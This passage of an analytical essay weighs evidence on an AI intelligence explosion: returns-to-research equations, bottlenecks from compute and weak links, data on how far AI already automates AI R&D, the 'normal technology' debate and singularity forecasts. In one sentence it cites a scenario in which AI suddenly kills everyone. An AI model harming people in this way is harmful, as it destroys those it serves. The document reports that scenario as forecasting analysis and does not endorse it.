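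Ord's discussion of chess shows a weakness in this evidence. Players' strength is usually measured in Elo, a logarithmic scale on which each gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten. Steady growth in Elo is therefore exponential growth in the odds. Neither scale is the true one, so whether progress counts as linear or exponential depends partly on which scale is used. Thorstad could fairly answer that this makes a claim like "a thousand times human intelligence" hard to interpret. But the argument for a self-improvement loop requires only a measure of how much AI research the machines can do.

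### An equation for the loop

In Bostrom's account of the loop, the rate at which intelligence improves equals the design effort divided by recalcitrance, his term for how hard the next improvement is. Thorstad objects that Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance often amount to a few easy early gains. For example, people could quickly speed up the first computer emulation of a brain, but Bostrom himself expected diminishing returns soon after that.

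Economists who study innovation use an equation that makes the same trade-off precise. Let *A* be the quality of AI software. One way to measure it is by how little computing power a system needs to do a given job. Let *L* be the amount of research labour. Then:

progress in *A* per year = constant × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*)

The number *λ* (lambda) measures how much extra researchers speed up progress. If *λ* is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the speed of progress. If it is 0.5, doubling them makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. The number *β* (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, every doubling of *A* divides the growth rate by 2^*β*, so the growth rate halves if *β* is 1.

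Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. If better software halves the computing power that each AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Research labour is then proportional to *A*, and *A* can replace *L* in the equation:

progress in *A* per year = constant × *A*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*) = constant × *A*^(1+*λ*−*β*)

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate:

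growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*^(*λ*−*β*)

The growth rate rises as *A* rises if *λ* is greater than *β*. Researchers usually express this condition as a ratio, *r* = *λ*/*β*, called the returns to research effort. Roughly, *r* is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research behind it doubles. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of research improves the software by more than enough to produce the next doubling, and growth keeps accelerating, while if *r* is below 1, the improvement is too small to do so and growth slows down.

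The table shows how long successive doublings of *A* would take if *β* were 1 and the first doubling took six months.

| *r* | 2nd doubling | 3rd doubling | 10th doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7.4 months | 9.1 months | 39 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.4 | 4.5 months | 3.4 months | 2 weeks |

Ord uses *r* for the exponent 1 + *λ* − *β*, whereas all the values of *r* given here are the ratio *λ*/*β*. Both quantities pass 1 where *λ* equals *β*, but they usually differ elsewhere. If *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.3, the ratio is 2 and the exponent is 1.3.

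The equation treats a better AI system as a larger number of equally good ones, which leaves out an important part of Good's argument. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this has the odd implication that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Ord says that the equation describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence. He regards it as something like a lower bound, because AI systems doing research could also work on making themselves more intelligent whenever that was more useful.

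### Infinity in seventeen months

If *r* stays above 1, the equation gives hyperbolic growth and therefore a mathematical singularity. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) calculated when it would occur, using *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, values that Chan and colleagues had averaged from earlier estimates. Because *λ* exceeds *β* by 0.39, each doubling of *A* raises the growth rate by 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long.

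If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next four take 3.4, 2.6, 2.0 and 1.5 months, and the whole infinite series adds up to 19.0 months. Li and colleagues' main figure is lower, at 16.65 months, because they use 4.5 months as the doubling time implied by the initial growth rate. Growth speeds up from the first day, so the first doubling takes only 3.9 months.

Chan and colleagues also give a figure of about 17 months, but for the time until progress becomes ten times as fast as today, when five weeks would bring what now takes a year. On a hyperbolic curve the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left, so progress is ten times as fast when a tenth of the 19 months remains. By then the software would have to be about 370 times as good as at the start.

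Li and colleagues say their numbers are not forecasts of AI development. They were studying the effect of ideas arriving at random. If each idea improves the software by 1%, the date of the explosion hardly varies, with a 90% range of 15.5 to 17.9 months, but if each idea doubles the software's quality, the range is 9.7 to 31.9 months. Uncertainty about *r* matters more than the random arrival of ideas. With one assumed spread of values, *r* was above 1 only 74% of the time, and in 15% of those cases the explosion took more than five years.

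Training a new system takes time, and the system can't help with research until it is ready. When Li and colleagues add a fixed delay of any length to the loop, *A* never becomes infinite, however high *r* is. It still grows very fast. With a delay of three months, the logarithm of *A* eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so *A* could go from a thousand to a million in one such period and from a million to a trillion in the next.

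### Why an infinity needs ever shorter rounds

Ord proved a more general result about such loops:

1. The loop runs in rounds. In each round, AI systems make an improvement that then helps with the next one. The time this takes is the generation time.
2. Each round adds a finite amount of capability, even if the amount is huge.
3. Capability can therefore become infinite by a certain date only if infinitely many rounds fit in before that date.
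4. They fit only if the generation times shrink towards zero fast enough to have a finite sum. Rounds of 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛ of a year, and so on, add up to two years. Rounds of 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit.
5. The gains also have to add up to more than any finite amount.

There is a singularity if the conditions in steps 4 and 5 both hold, and otherwise there is none.

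Whether self-improvement leads to a singularity depends much more on how quickly generation times shrink than on the size of the gains. A singularity occurs if infinitely many generations fit into a finite time and each adds at least the same small amount of capability. If generation times shrink even slightly too slowly to meet the first condition, there is no singularity, even if every generation multiplies capability by an enormous and growing factor. An example published by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985 meets both conditions. AI systems do the research that doubles computing speed, and each doubling makes them work twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

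Ord thinks it very unlikely that real generation times could shrink to zero. An AI system can rewrite its own instructions and tools in seconds, but it would soon run out of such improvements. Better methods for the main stage of training take months to have an effect, and a new kind of chipmaking machine takes decades. If a round of improvement has a minimum length, the growth rate would climb while machines replaced people, settle at a very high level, and fall as the systems approached some limit. Growth would be faster than exponential for part of that time but would not head for infinity. Ord considers this the normal case for a self-improvement loop.

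This is a good reason to reject models in which intelligence becomes infinite on a certain date, such as a literal reading of Bostrom's 18 months, but only a weak reason to reject Good's conclusion, since machines could far surpass people without becoming infinitely intelligent. Ord warns that even a tenfold speed-up, with no further acceleration, would bring a decade of progress every year.

The theorem also implies that no finite stretch of data can settle whether there will be a singularity, because that depends on the entire future course of the loop. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on, it would never reach infinity, though many people would take those first three months for the beginning of a singularity.

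### How large *r* is

Li and colleagues used values from *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared past improvements in AI software with growth in research effort, measured by the number of people who published papers in each field. Their central estimates of *r* for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, according to Chan and colleagues. The 90% ranges are wide (0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2), and only the last, for language models, lies entirely above 1. Tadepalli also lists an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess, from *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Ho.

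These figures make an *r* above 1 somewhat more likely than not, but they may be unreliable. Computing power grew quickly over the same period, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from having more chips. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when training uses a lot of computing power but fairly small ones when it doesn't. With a fixed stock of chips, *r* would probably be lower. The average *λ* of 1.40 is also suspicious, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, while under the theory behind the equation the pace should at most double.

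Other errors go the opposite way. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run and ignore the possibility that one brilliant researcher could achieve what no number of mediocre ones could. Existing estimates also measure how much compute it takes to train a system, while the size of an AI workforce depends on how much it takes to run one.

The value of *r* describes only what happens after AI has taken over all the research, so even a precise estimate wouldn't be evidence that this will happen. Tadepalli therefore built a model in which AI takes over research gradually. In his model, an explosion needs two kinds of progress, and more of one can't make up for a lack of the other.

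AI can improve in capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all, and in efficiency, how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. If it becomes more efficient at 90% of the tasks but can't do the rest, research can go only as fast as people do the other 10%. If it learns to do more tasks but becomes no more efficient, the same chips have to cover more work and the AI workforce doesn't grow.

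Tadepalli calculated a version of *r* for each kind of progress, and both have to be above 1. He got 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52, and 3.45 for capability, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. When he drew values at random from the published ranges, both were above 1 in 49% of the draws. He warns that this isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are poor and come mostly from the past. The more robust finding is that the value for efficiency was lower than the one for capability in 80% of the draws. Better data on efficiency would also help most, since published estimates of how fast it improves differ by a factor of ten.

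### Whether a shortage of chips would stop the loop

Tadepalli's model covers only the computing power that runs AI researchers. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so a million extra researchers would achieve little if they all had to wait for the same chips. This constraint may be the most serious obstacle to an explosion that relies on software alone. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development went to experiments and 10% to the final training of its models.

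The dispute is about how large the experiments have to be. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that if experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not cause an explosion. More efficient software wouldn't solve the problem, because although it would reduce the compute each experiment needs, it would also make the largest training runs more powerful, and the experiments would have to keep up with them.

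If small experiments are enough, the obstacle mostly disappears. Researchers can already predict some results for large systems from very small ones, and AI researchers might get better at this. But some ideas show their value only at large scale. Nobody has the data to settle this, and the companies that could collect it haven't published it.

The stock of chips will also grow. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that worldwide computing power for AI more than triples every year, and better AI brings in money to buy more chips. So a loop that wouldn't accelerate through better software alone might still do so with new chips, though more slowly, because people have to build them.

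A shortage of data could slow progress in some fields more than others. Chan and colleagues use a projection that the stock of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain the current pace of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, AI systems can make their own training data by trying a problem and checking the answer. Much AI research works this way too, since a system can change some code, run it and see whether the result improves. In biology, checking an answer may require a slow and expensive experiment.

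Cunningham and colleagues therefore think progress is more likely to accelerate in a narrow set of abilities than in a broad one in the near term. AI could become extremely good at improving algorithms and solving mathematical problems while getting better much more slowly at work that is hard to check. That would be a real feedback loop, but the resulting AI would fall short of Good's machine, which is better than people at every intellectual activity.

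### How much AI already speeds up AI research

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews conducted in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations. The researchers broadly agreed that AI systems would progress from assistants to autonomous developers. They disagreed about what would follow, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at leading AI companies.

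The part they agreed on has since advanced a lot. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. Code is only part of research, so a more informative figure is the share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Li and colleagues note that by mid-August, AI agents at OpenAI were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday.

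These numbers show rapid automation, but they don't measure how much faster research goes. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. People also use AI for the rest, so the true effect could be larger. But the calculation shows why most of the speed-up comes late, when very little work is left for people.

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could run enough AI systems to do the work of 20 million researchers, though they allow for a tenfold error in either direction. They estimate that the computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day. In one test of AI research skills, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, and dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million. The estimate assumes that the systems do research as well as human experts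 and cost no more to run than today's.

AI systems can't yet do all of AI research as well as people can. GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's own research debugging problems, which experienced people can solve in hours or days. But the length of the tasks that AI can do is growing quickly. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures it by how long skilled people take to do tasks that an AI system completes half the time. This "time horizon" doubled about every seven months at first, and about every three months since 2024. If that pace continued, AI systems would complete research projects that take people several months by the middle of 2028.

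Ord advises caution about time horizons, which resemble an engineer's measure of how long a machine runs before it fails. A system that never made a mistake on a certain kind of task would have an infinite time horizon, but it might still be unable to learn from experience or think of anything original. So a steeply rising curve is good evidence that AI is becoming more reliable at the kinds of work in METR's test, but weaker evidence that it could take over research completely.

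Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the strength of the loop, using an index that combines many AI test results into one score. They estimate that raising the score by one point requires algorithms to be about 15% more efficient, and that 1% more research effort makes algorithms about 1% more efficient. A one-point gain therefore leads to another only if it makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

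They then compared this threshold with experience. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, the score rose by 16 points. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that AI had made them about four times as productive, or 9% more productive per point. Passing the threshold over the same 16 points would have taken a ninefold gain. The loop was therefore a little over half as strong as it needed to be to speed up without more people or chips. That estimate may be too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. But 9% is an average over more than a year in which the effect was growing, so the latest systems are probably closer to the threshold.

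According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. They take this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research. But the figure measures what goes into the research, not how much faster the results come out. Li and colleagues note that OpenAI acknowledged in September that human guidance was still important.

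The 15% threshold is uncertain too. To calculate it, Cunningham and colleagues assumed that algorithms become three times as efficient every year and that research effort also triples. They list another estimate of the efficiency gain, tenfold a year. If research effort still tripled, that would lower the threshold to about 7%, and a gain of 9% a point would be enough. But research effort has probably been growing faster too, now that AI does so much of the work, which would raise the threshold again. Estimates of the computing power used to train models since 2024 are too uncertain to show which efficiency figure is right.

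## What would have to change for humanity to be transformed

Much better AI would transform humanity only if people used it in workplaces, hospitals and governments, and if that use changed how they live. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish work that AI could do from work that it does, since slow adoption or regulation can keep people in jobs that machines could take over.

### Growth, work and bodies

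A transformed humanity could mean an economy that grows explosively, a world that no longer needs human labour, or people with different bodies and minds. Any of these could happen without the others, and each needs its own test.

*Explosive growth* usually means growth in world output of about 30% a year. At that rate, output doubles in 2.6 years, whereas the latest doubling took 19, and grows almost fourteenfold in a decade. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) count growth as explosive only if output is more than 30% above its highest level in any earlier year, which rules out recoveries. If a war halved output and rebuilding then raised it by 40%, the world would still be poorer than before the war. They put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at about even.

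A single year's figures could show that explosive growth had happened, but the world could also change drastically without such a year. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several growth scenarios, including one from Yudkowsky in which growth stays at about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone.

*An end to the need for human labour* would mean that machines did everything people do at least as well and more cheaply. One test is whether output would fall if everyone stopped working. Labour's share of national income is a rough measure of this, because employers pay for work that they can't get more cheaply elsewhere. If that share were close to zero by 2100, the need for labour would more or less have ended. Employment figures are a poor test, since people might stop working because they were rich, or keep jobs that law or custom reserved for them.

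*Changed bodies and minds* covers much longer lives, merging with machines, and uploading, which means copying a mind into a computer where it would continue to think. Anyone aged 150 in 2100 would have been born in 1950, so the ages people reach by then can't show much about longer lives. Death rates could show a change sooner. An American aged 40 has roughly a 0.2% chance of dying within a year. If that risk stopped rising with age, people would live another 500 years on average.

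Merging with machines would transform humanity only if people with brain implants could think better than equally able people with ordinary computers, and if a large part of the population had such implants. Restoring lost speech or movement would not be enough. Uploading would be the hardest change to confirm. A copy might have someone's memories and convince their friends that it was them, but its behaviour couldn't show whether it felt anything or was the same person.

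### A century in a decade

To make very fast progress easier to imagine, the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse ask in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) what would have happened if the discoveries and inventions of 1925 to 2025 had all come in the decade after 1925. People would have walked on the moon in 1929. The first test of an atomic bomb would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. If politics had sped up as well, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

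The danger of faster technological progress comes from the things that don't speed up with it. If everything went ten times as fast, history would take the same course in less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse instead imagine that technology advances as it really did from 1925 to 2025, but people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They would have a tenth of the usual time to understand each invention and decide what to do about it. Institutions are slow too. In 2020 an American advisory committee didn't meet to consider the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine until almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the regulator has to announce such meetings 15 days ahead.

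MacAskill and Moorhouse think something like this is likely, because the amount of thinking AI does is growing much faster than the amount people do. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. If AI did 1% as much research as people, and that amount grew tenfold every year, total research would grow by about 14% in the first year, 83% in the second and 430% in the third. This assumes that AI research can replace human research. If ideas were getting harder to find, ten times as much research would bring less than ten times as many discoveries.

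MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the fastest progress in fields where researchers can work by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and slower progress where experiments are slow or expensive, as in particle physics and drug development. So even if AI speeds up research, changes to the human body might come late. Testing whether a drug adds twenty years to people's lives takes a long time, unless researchers find an early sign that reliably predicts the result.

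Even a century of progress in a decade might not count as explosive growth. *AI and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) puts long-run American growth at roughly 2% a year. At 2%, an economy becomes 7.2 times as large in a century. To do that in ten years, it would have to grow 22% a year, which is still below the usual threshold for explosive growth. It would reach 22% only if factories, hospitals and laws kept up with the inventions.

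### Why the slowest tasks could hold back the rest

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to become a smaller part of the economy. Their products get cheaper, and people spend a growing share of their money on services that improve slowly. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) apply this to AI and suggest that growth may depend more on "what is essential and yet hard to improve" than on what an economy does well.

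The tenfold limit on research that is nine-tenths automated applies to other work too. Suppose a boatyard has 100 workers and builds 100 boats a year, so each boat takes a year of one worker's labor. If machines take over 90% of that labor and do it instantly, each boat takes only a tenth of a worker's year. If all 100 workers move to the remaining tasks, the yard can build at most 1,000 boats a year. If only the ten people who already did those tasks know how to do them, the yard still builds 100.

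The tasks that still need humans limit how far output can rise, but not how fast it reaches that limit. If a whole economy became ten times as productive within nine years, it would grow by about 29% a year and then slow down. The limit also rises faster as fewer human tasks remain. If machines took over another tenth of all tasks every year, the limit would rise by 11% in the first year and by 100% in the ninth. In the tenth year, with no human tasks left, this limit would disappear.

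A tenfold limit also assumes that the economy needs every task in fixed proportions. In practice people can buy more of what has become cheap and less of what has stayed expensive. Economists measure this flexibility with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma). Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a formula in which *Y*₁, *Y*₂ and so on are the amounts of each task that get done:

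output = (*Y*₁^((σ−1)/σ) + *Y*₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

If σ is 0.5, this becomes 1 ÷ (1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂ + …). With ten tasks and one worker on each, every *Y* is 1 and output is 0.1. If machines then do unlimited amounts of nine tasks, those nine terms fall to zero. All ten workers can move to the last task, and output rises a hundredfold to 10, compared with a tenfold rise in the boatyard. If σ is 1 or more, output can grow without limit.

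Jones and Tonetti assume that σ is well below 1, so that every task is a possible "weak link". They calculate that American businesses would have missed out on 87% of their productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if they had automated no more tasks after 1950. The figure is rough, since they used ChatGPT to work out which tasks had been automated and when. But it supports the idea that growth comes mainly from automating more tasks, and much less from improving the machines that do already automated ones.

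Their forecasts show that the weak-links argument settles little by itself. If automation continues as it has in American business generally, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060. Infinite income is impossible, but the model does imply that growth could become explosive once machines do the last tasks. The dispute is therefore largely about when that will happen. In Jones's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. A blog post, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), predicts at least 30% because of earlier automation.

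Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who cite bottlenecks rarely calculate how much growth the bottlenecks would allow. The complaint is fair, because even a ceiling of ten times today's output would allow years of explosive growth. *Beware arguments from cost disease* (2025) adds that total growth could stay slow while AI transformed large parts of the economy and living standards rose a great deal. For example, cheap, excellent medicine would change people's lives even if they spent the savings on services such as haircuts.

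### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2017) looked for signs of a coming economic singularity, which he defined as growth above 20% a year, fast enough to double output in less than four years. In his model, it depends on whether information can replace the other things that production needs, such as labour, energy and materials. If it can do so easily enough (an elasticity of substitution, σ, above 1), computers and software become a growing share of production, and since they help to make more computers and software, growth keeps speeding up.

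In one simulation he set σ at 1.25 and let capital, which here means computers and software, become 10% more productive every year. Growth exploded after about 70 years. By then capital received almost all income, but wages were rising by 200% a year because even a tiny share of the enormous output was a lot. So workers need not become poorer if labour's share of income falls to near zero.

Nordhaus compared the model's predictions with American data, most of it from the years up to about 2015.

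| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour (σ above 1) | Unclear: σ is close to 1 |
| Productivity growth is rising | No: it peaked in the 1950s and was about 1% a year in 2000–2014 |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes: by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
| Capital is growing faster and faster relative to output | No: the ratio fell slowly |
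| Information technology is a rising share of capital | Yes, but at that pace it would take more than a century to dominate |
| Unmeasured gains from computing show up in other industries | No |

He also checked whether spending was moving towards the goods whose prices fell fastest, which would raise growth. The share spent on such goods had instead fallen slightly. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

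He used the two positive signs to estimate how long it would take. In his simulation, growth passes 20% when capital's share of income reaches about 80%. Extending the recent trend in a straight line puts that at around 2100, give or take 20 years. But in his theory, capital's share should rise faster as the singularity approaches, so if the theory is right, that date is probably too late. If capital's share rose for some other reason, such as higher house prices, the trend can't be used to date the singularity.

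The final version of the paper, Nordhaus (2021), came out in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* before ChatGPT existed. Its tests are still useful, but the results describe an economy without today's AI. One of those results has probably changed. Nordhaus found that computers were a shrinking share of capital in the most recent years he studied, but companies around the world more than doubled their investment in AI in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). This is evidence of more spending, but the most important test is still whether productivity growth rises.

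### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world about as much and about as slowly as electricity did. They made this case in an April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, and restated it that autumn in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. In the guide, they write that benefits and risks come from deploying AI, not from developing it, and that there is a long chain of causes between the two.

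In a World Bank talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the path from AI research to social change into four stages. Researchers find new methods, companies build products, individuals start to use them, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit. A model that passes the bar exam still can't do a lawyer's job, because that job is different from answering exam questions. A product that works most of the time may not be safe enough for a hospital. Even a good product may achieve little until a firm reorganises around it, as factories had to do for electric motors. Narayanan therefore expects the transformative effects to take decades.

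Much of the evidence shows that people use AI lightly. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which work through a problem before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on a given day.

None of this depends on AI's abilities levelling off. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, because the limits they have in mind are outside the machines. Their view is harder to test if breakthroughs don't count as evidence against it. But they did say they were more likely to be wrong if AI began to improve itself recursively.

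The best-known reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. The reply argues that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads, while Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious. Hospitals may take years to approve an AI system for detecting sepsis, but doctors can ask a chatbot about a patient today without anyone's approval. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The difference suggests that the measured rate depends heavily on what a survey counts as use.

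The AI Futures Project also thinks that the only users who matter at first are AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company doesn't need a regulator's permission to use its own model for research. This argument is good for the self-improvement loop, where adoption is clearly fast. It is weaker for building factories or testing drugs, unless superintelligent machines could find ways around the delays involved. The AI Futures Project expects that they could, while Narayanan and Kapoor doubt it.

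Another reply, *AI is not normal technology*, argues that slow effects would not show that AI is a normal technology, because even something unprecedented could have gradual effects at first.

The two camps later found they agreed on more than they had expected. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, they accept that AI is a normal technology until there is "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can, only faster and cheaper. They agree that things would not be normal at all if companies built and deployed such systems within ten years. They also forecast that in early 2029 people will still do most jobs and AI will not yet be able to discover new science independently.

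### Great abilities and small effects in late 2026

The part of that forecast about science already looks too cautious. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that within ten days in November 2026, AI systems helped to produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for 167 years, and results on several other major problems. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, the Princeton computer scientist Braverman (2026) lists the generalised Riemann hypothesis among the recent AI proofs and describes mathematicians as both fascinated and uneasy. People still chose the problems and supplied the initial strategies, so the AI systems may not quite have worked "independently".

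American jobs data for November 2026 show weak hiring, but nothing like an end to the need for human labour. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Unemployment still fell from 4.1% to 4.0%, which *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) attributes to people leaving the labour force, which shrank by a million over the year. The unemployment rate excludes people who have stopped looking for work, so it would miss some of the workers whom AI had displaced. The share of the population with a job is more informative, and it was 59.3%, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026).

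Both sides can explain this combination. MacAskill and Moorhouse predicted that mathematics would be among the first fields to speed up. The field also employs so few people that automating all of it would have no visible effect on jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI's abilities to run far ahead of its effects. Nearly 53% of people were using AI within three years, and Stanford HAI also cites studies that found productivity gains of about 15% in customer support and 26% in software development. But these are gains on particular tasks, far short of 30% annual growth across a whole economy.

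The gap might be a delay, because many of the most impressive results are only weeks or months old and companies take years to reorganise. Bottlenecks also imply a long period of small effects before any explosion in growth. If AI had instantly done 3.5% of all work, the top of the range for 2024, output could have risen by at most 3.6%. Even if it instantly did half of all work, output could only double. Effects would therefore be small at this stage even if machines were going to take over every task by 2050.

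Or the gap might never close. Some tasks may need people because customers want a person, the law requires one, or machines never become reliable enough. In that case AI could go on solving famous problems for decades while most adults still worked.

Radiology shows how hard it is to tell a limit on automation from a delay. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training as radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. Narayanan reports that forecasters expect the profession to grow for decades, although nobody seems to have identified a skill at which radiologists still beat AI. The job may include something that no list of tasks captures, which would be a limit, or the delay may come from hospitals, insurers and licensing boards that are slow to change.

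Comparing hospitals or firms that adopted AI early with similar ones that adopted it late would help show whether its effect on output is delayed or limited. If it is only delayed, output per worker at the early adopters should keep rising as they reorganise and hand over more tasks. If it is limited, output per worker should level off after the first gains, and people should still have to do the same tasks each time a better model comes out.

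## Predicted dates and how such predictions have fared

Forecasters have been predicting dates for a singularity since 1904, and some of those dates have already passed.

### Dates from 1904 to 2026

Henry Adams noted in 1904 that the world's coal output had doubled about every ten years since 1840. He thought that at that rate of progress, every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power. He later extended his law of acceleration from coal to thought. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) reports that he predicted in 1909 that progress would resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest.

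Adams got this date by assuming that each phase of history lasts for the square root of the number of years the previous one lasted. If the mechanical age ran for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, the electrical age would last about 17 years and the next phase about four, which leads to 1921. If the mechanical age ran until 2000, the same steps lead to about 2025. But the answer depends on the unit of time. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60 months, so the electrical age would last five years instead of 17.

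Good wrote in 1965 that it was more likely than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. In 1993 Vinge predicted, based on improvements in computer hardware, that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but the range he gave has not yet ended.

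The newest dates are for human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), and not for a singularity. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he expected AGI in two to three years, which means roughly 2028 or 2029 according to Kanchwala (2026), *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. In April he had thought AGI very likely within five years, and in June he expected it in three to five, according to a Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). The far end of his range moved from 2031 to 2029 between June and October.

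Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, distinguishes two levels of AGI. As The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* explains, *minimal AGI* can do the mental tasks that most people typically do. *Full AGI* can also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, and Legg expected it three to six years after minimal AGI. Superintelligence lies beyond both. In November 2026 Legg provisionally put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at 65%, as Digg reported that month.

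Hassabis means something closer to full AGI. He proposes testing whether a system that knows only what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Hassabis is therefore predicting faster progress, since the two men give similar dates but his is for a harder achievement.

These forecasts are for superhuman intelligence or a singularity:

| Forecaster | Year made | Prediction | Method | Result by December 2026 |
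|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 1904 | Control of unlimited power by 2000 | Growth in coal output | Failed |
| Adams | 1909 | Thought reaches its limit in 1921, or by 2025 | Square-root rule | Failed |
| Good | 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine by 2000, more likely than not | Judgement | Failed |
| Vinge | 1993 | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Hardware trends | Open |
| Kurzweil | 2005, kept in 2024 | Singularity in 2045 | Computing trends and a guessed threshold | Untested |

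And these are for human-level AI:

| Forecaster | Year made | Prediction | Method | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2005, kept in 2024 | A machine passes the Turing test by 2029 | Computing trends | Open, though AI has passed short versions |
| Legg | 2011 | Even chance of AGI by 2028 | Computing trends | Open |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI in 2028 or 2029 | Judgement | Untested |
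| Legg | November 2026 | 65% chance of minimal AGI before 2028 | Judgement | Untested |

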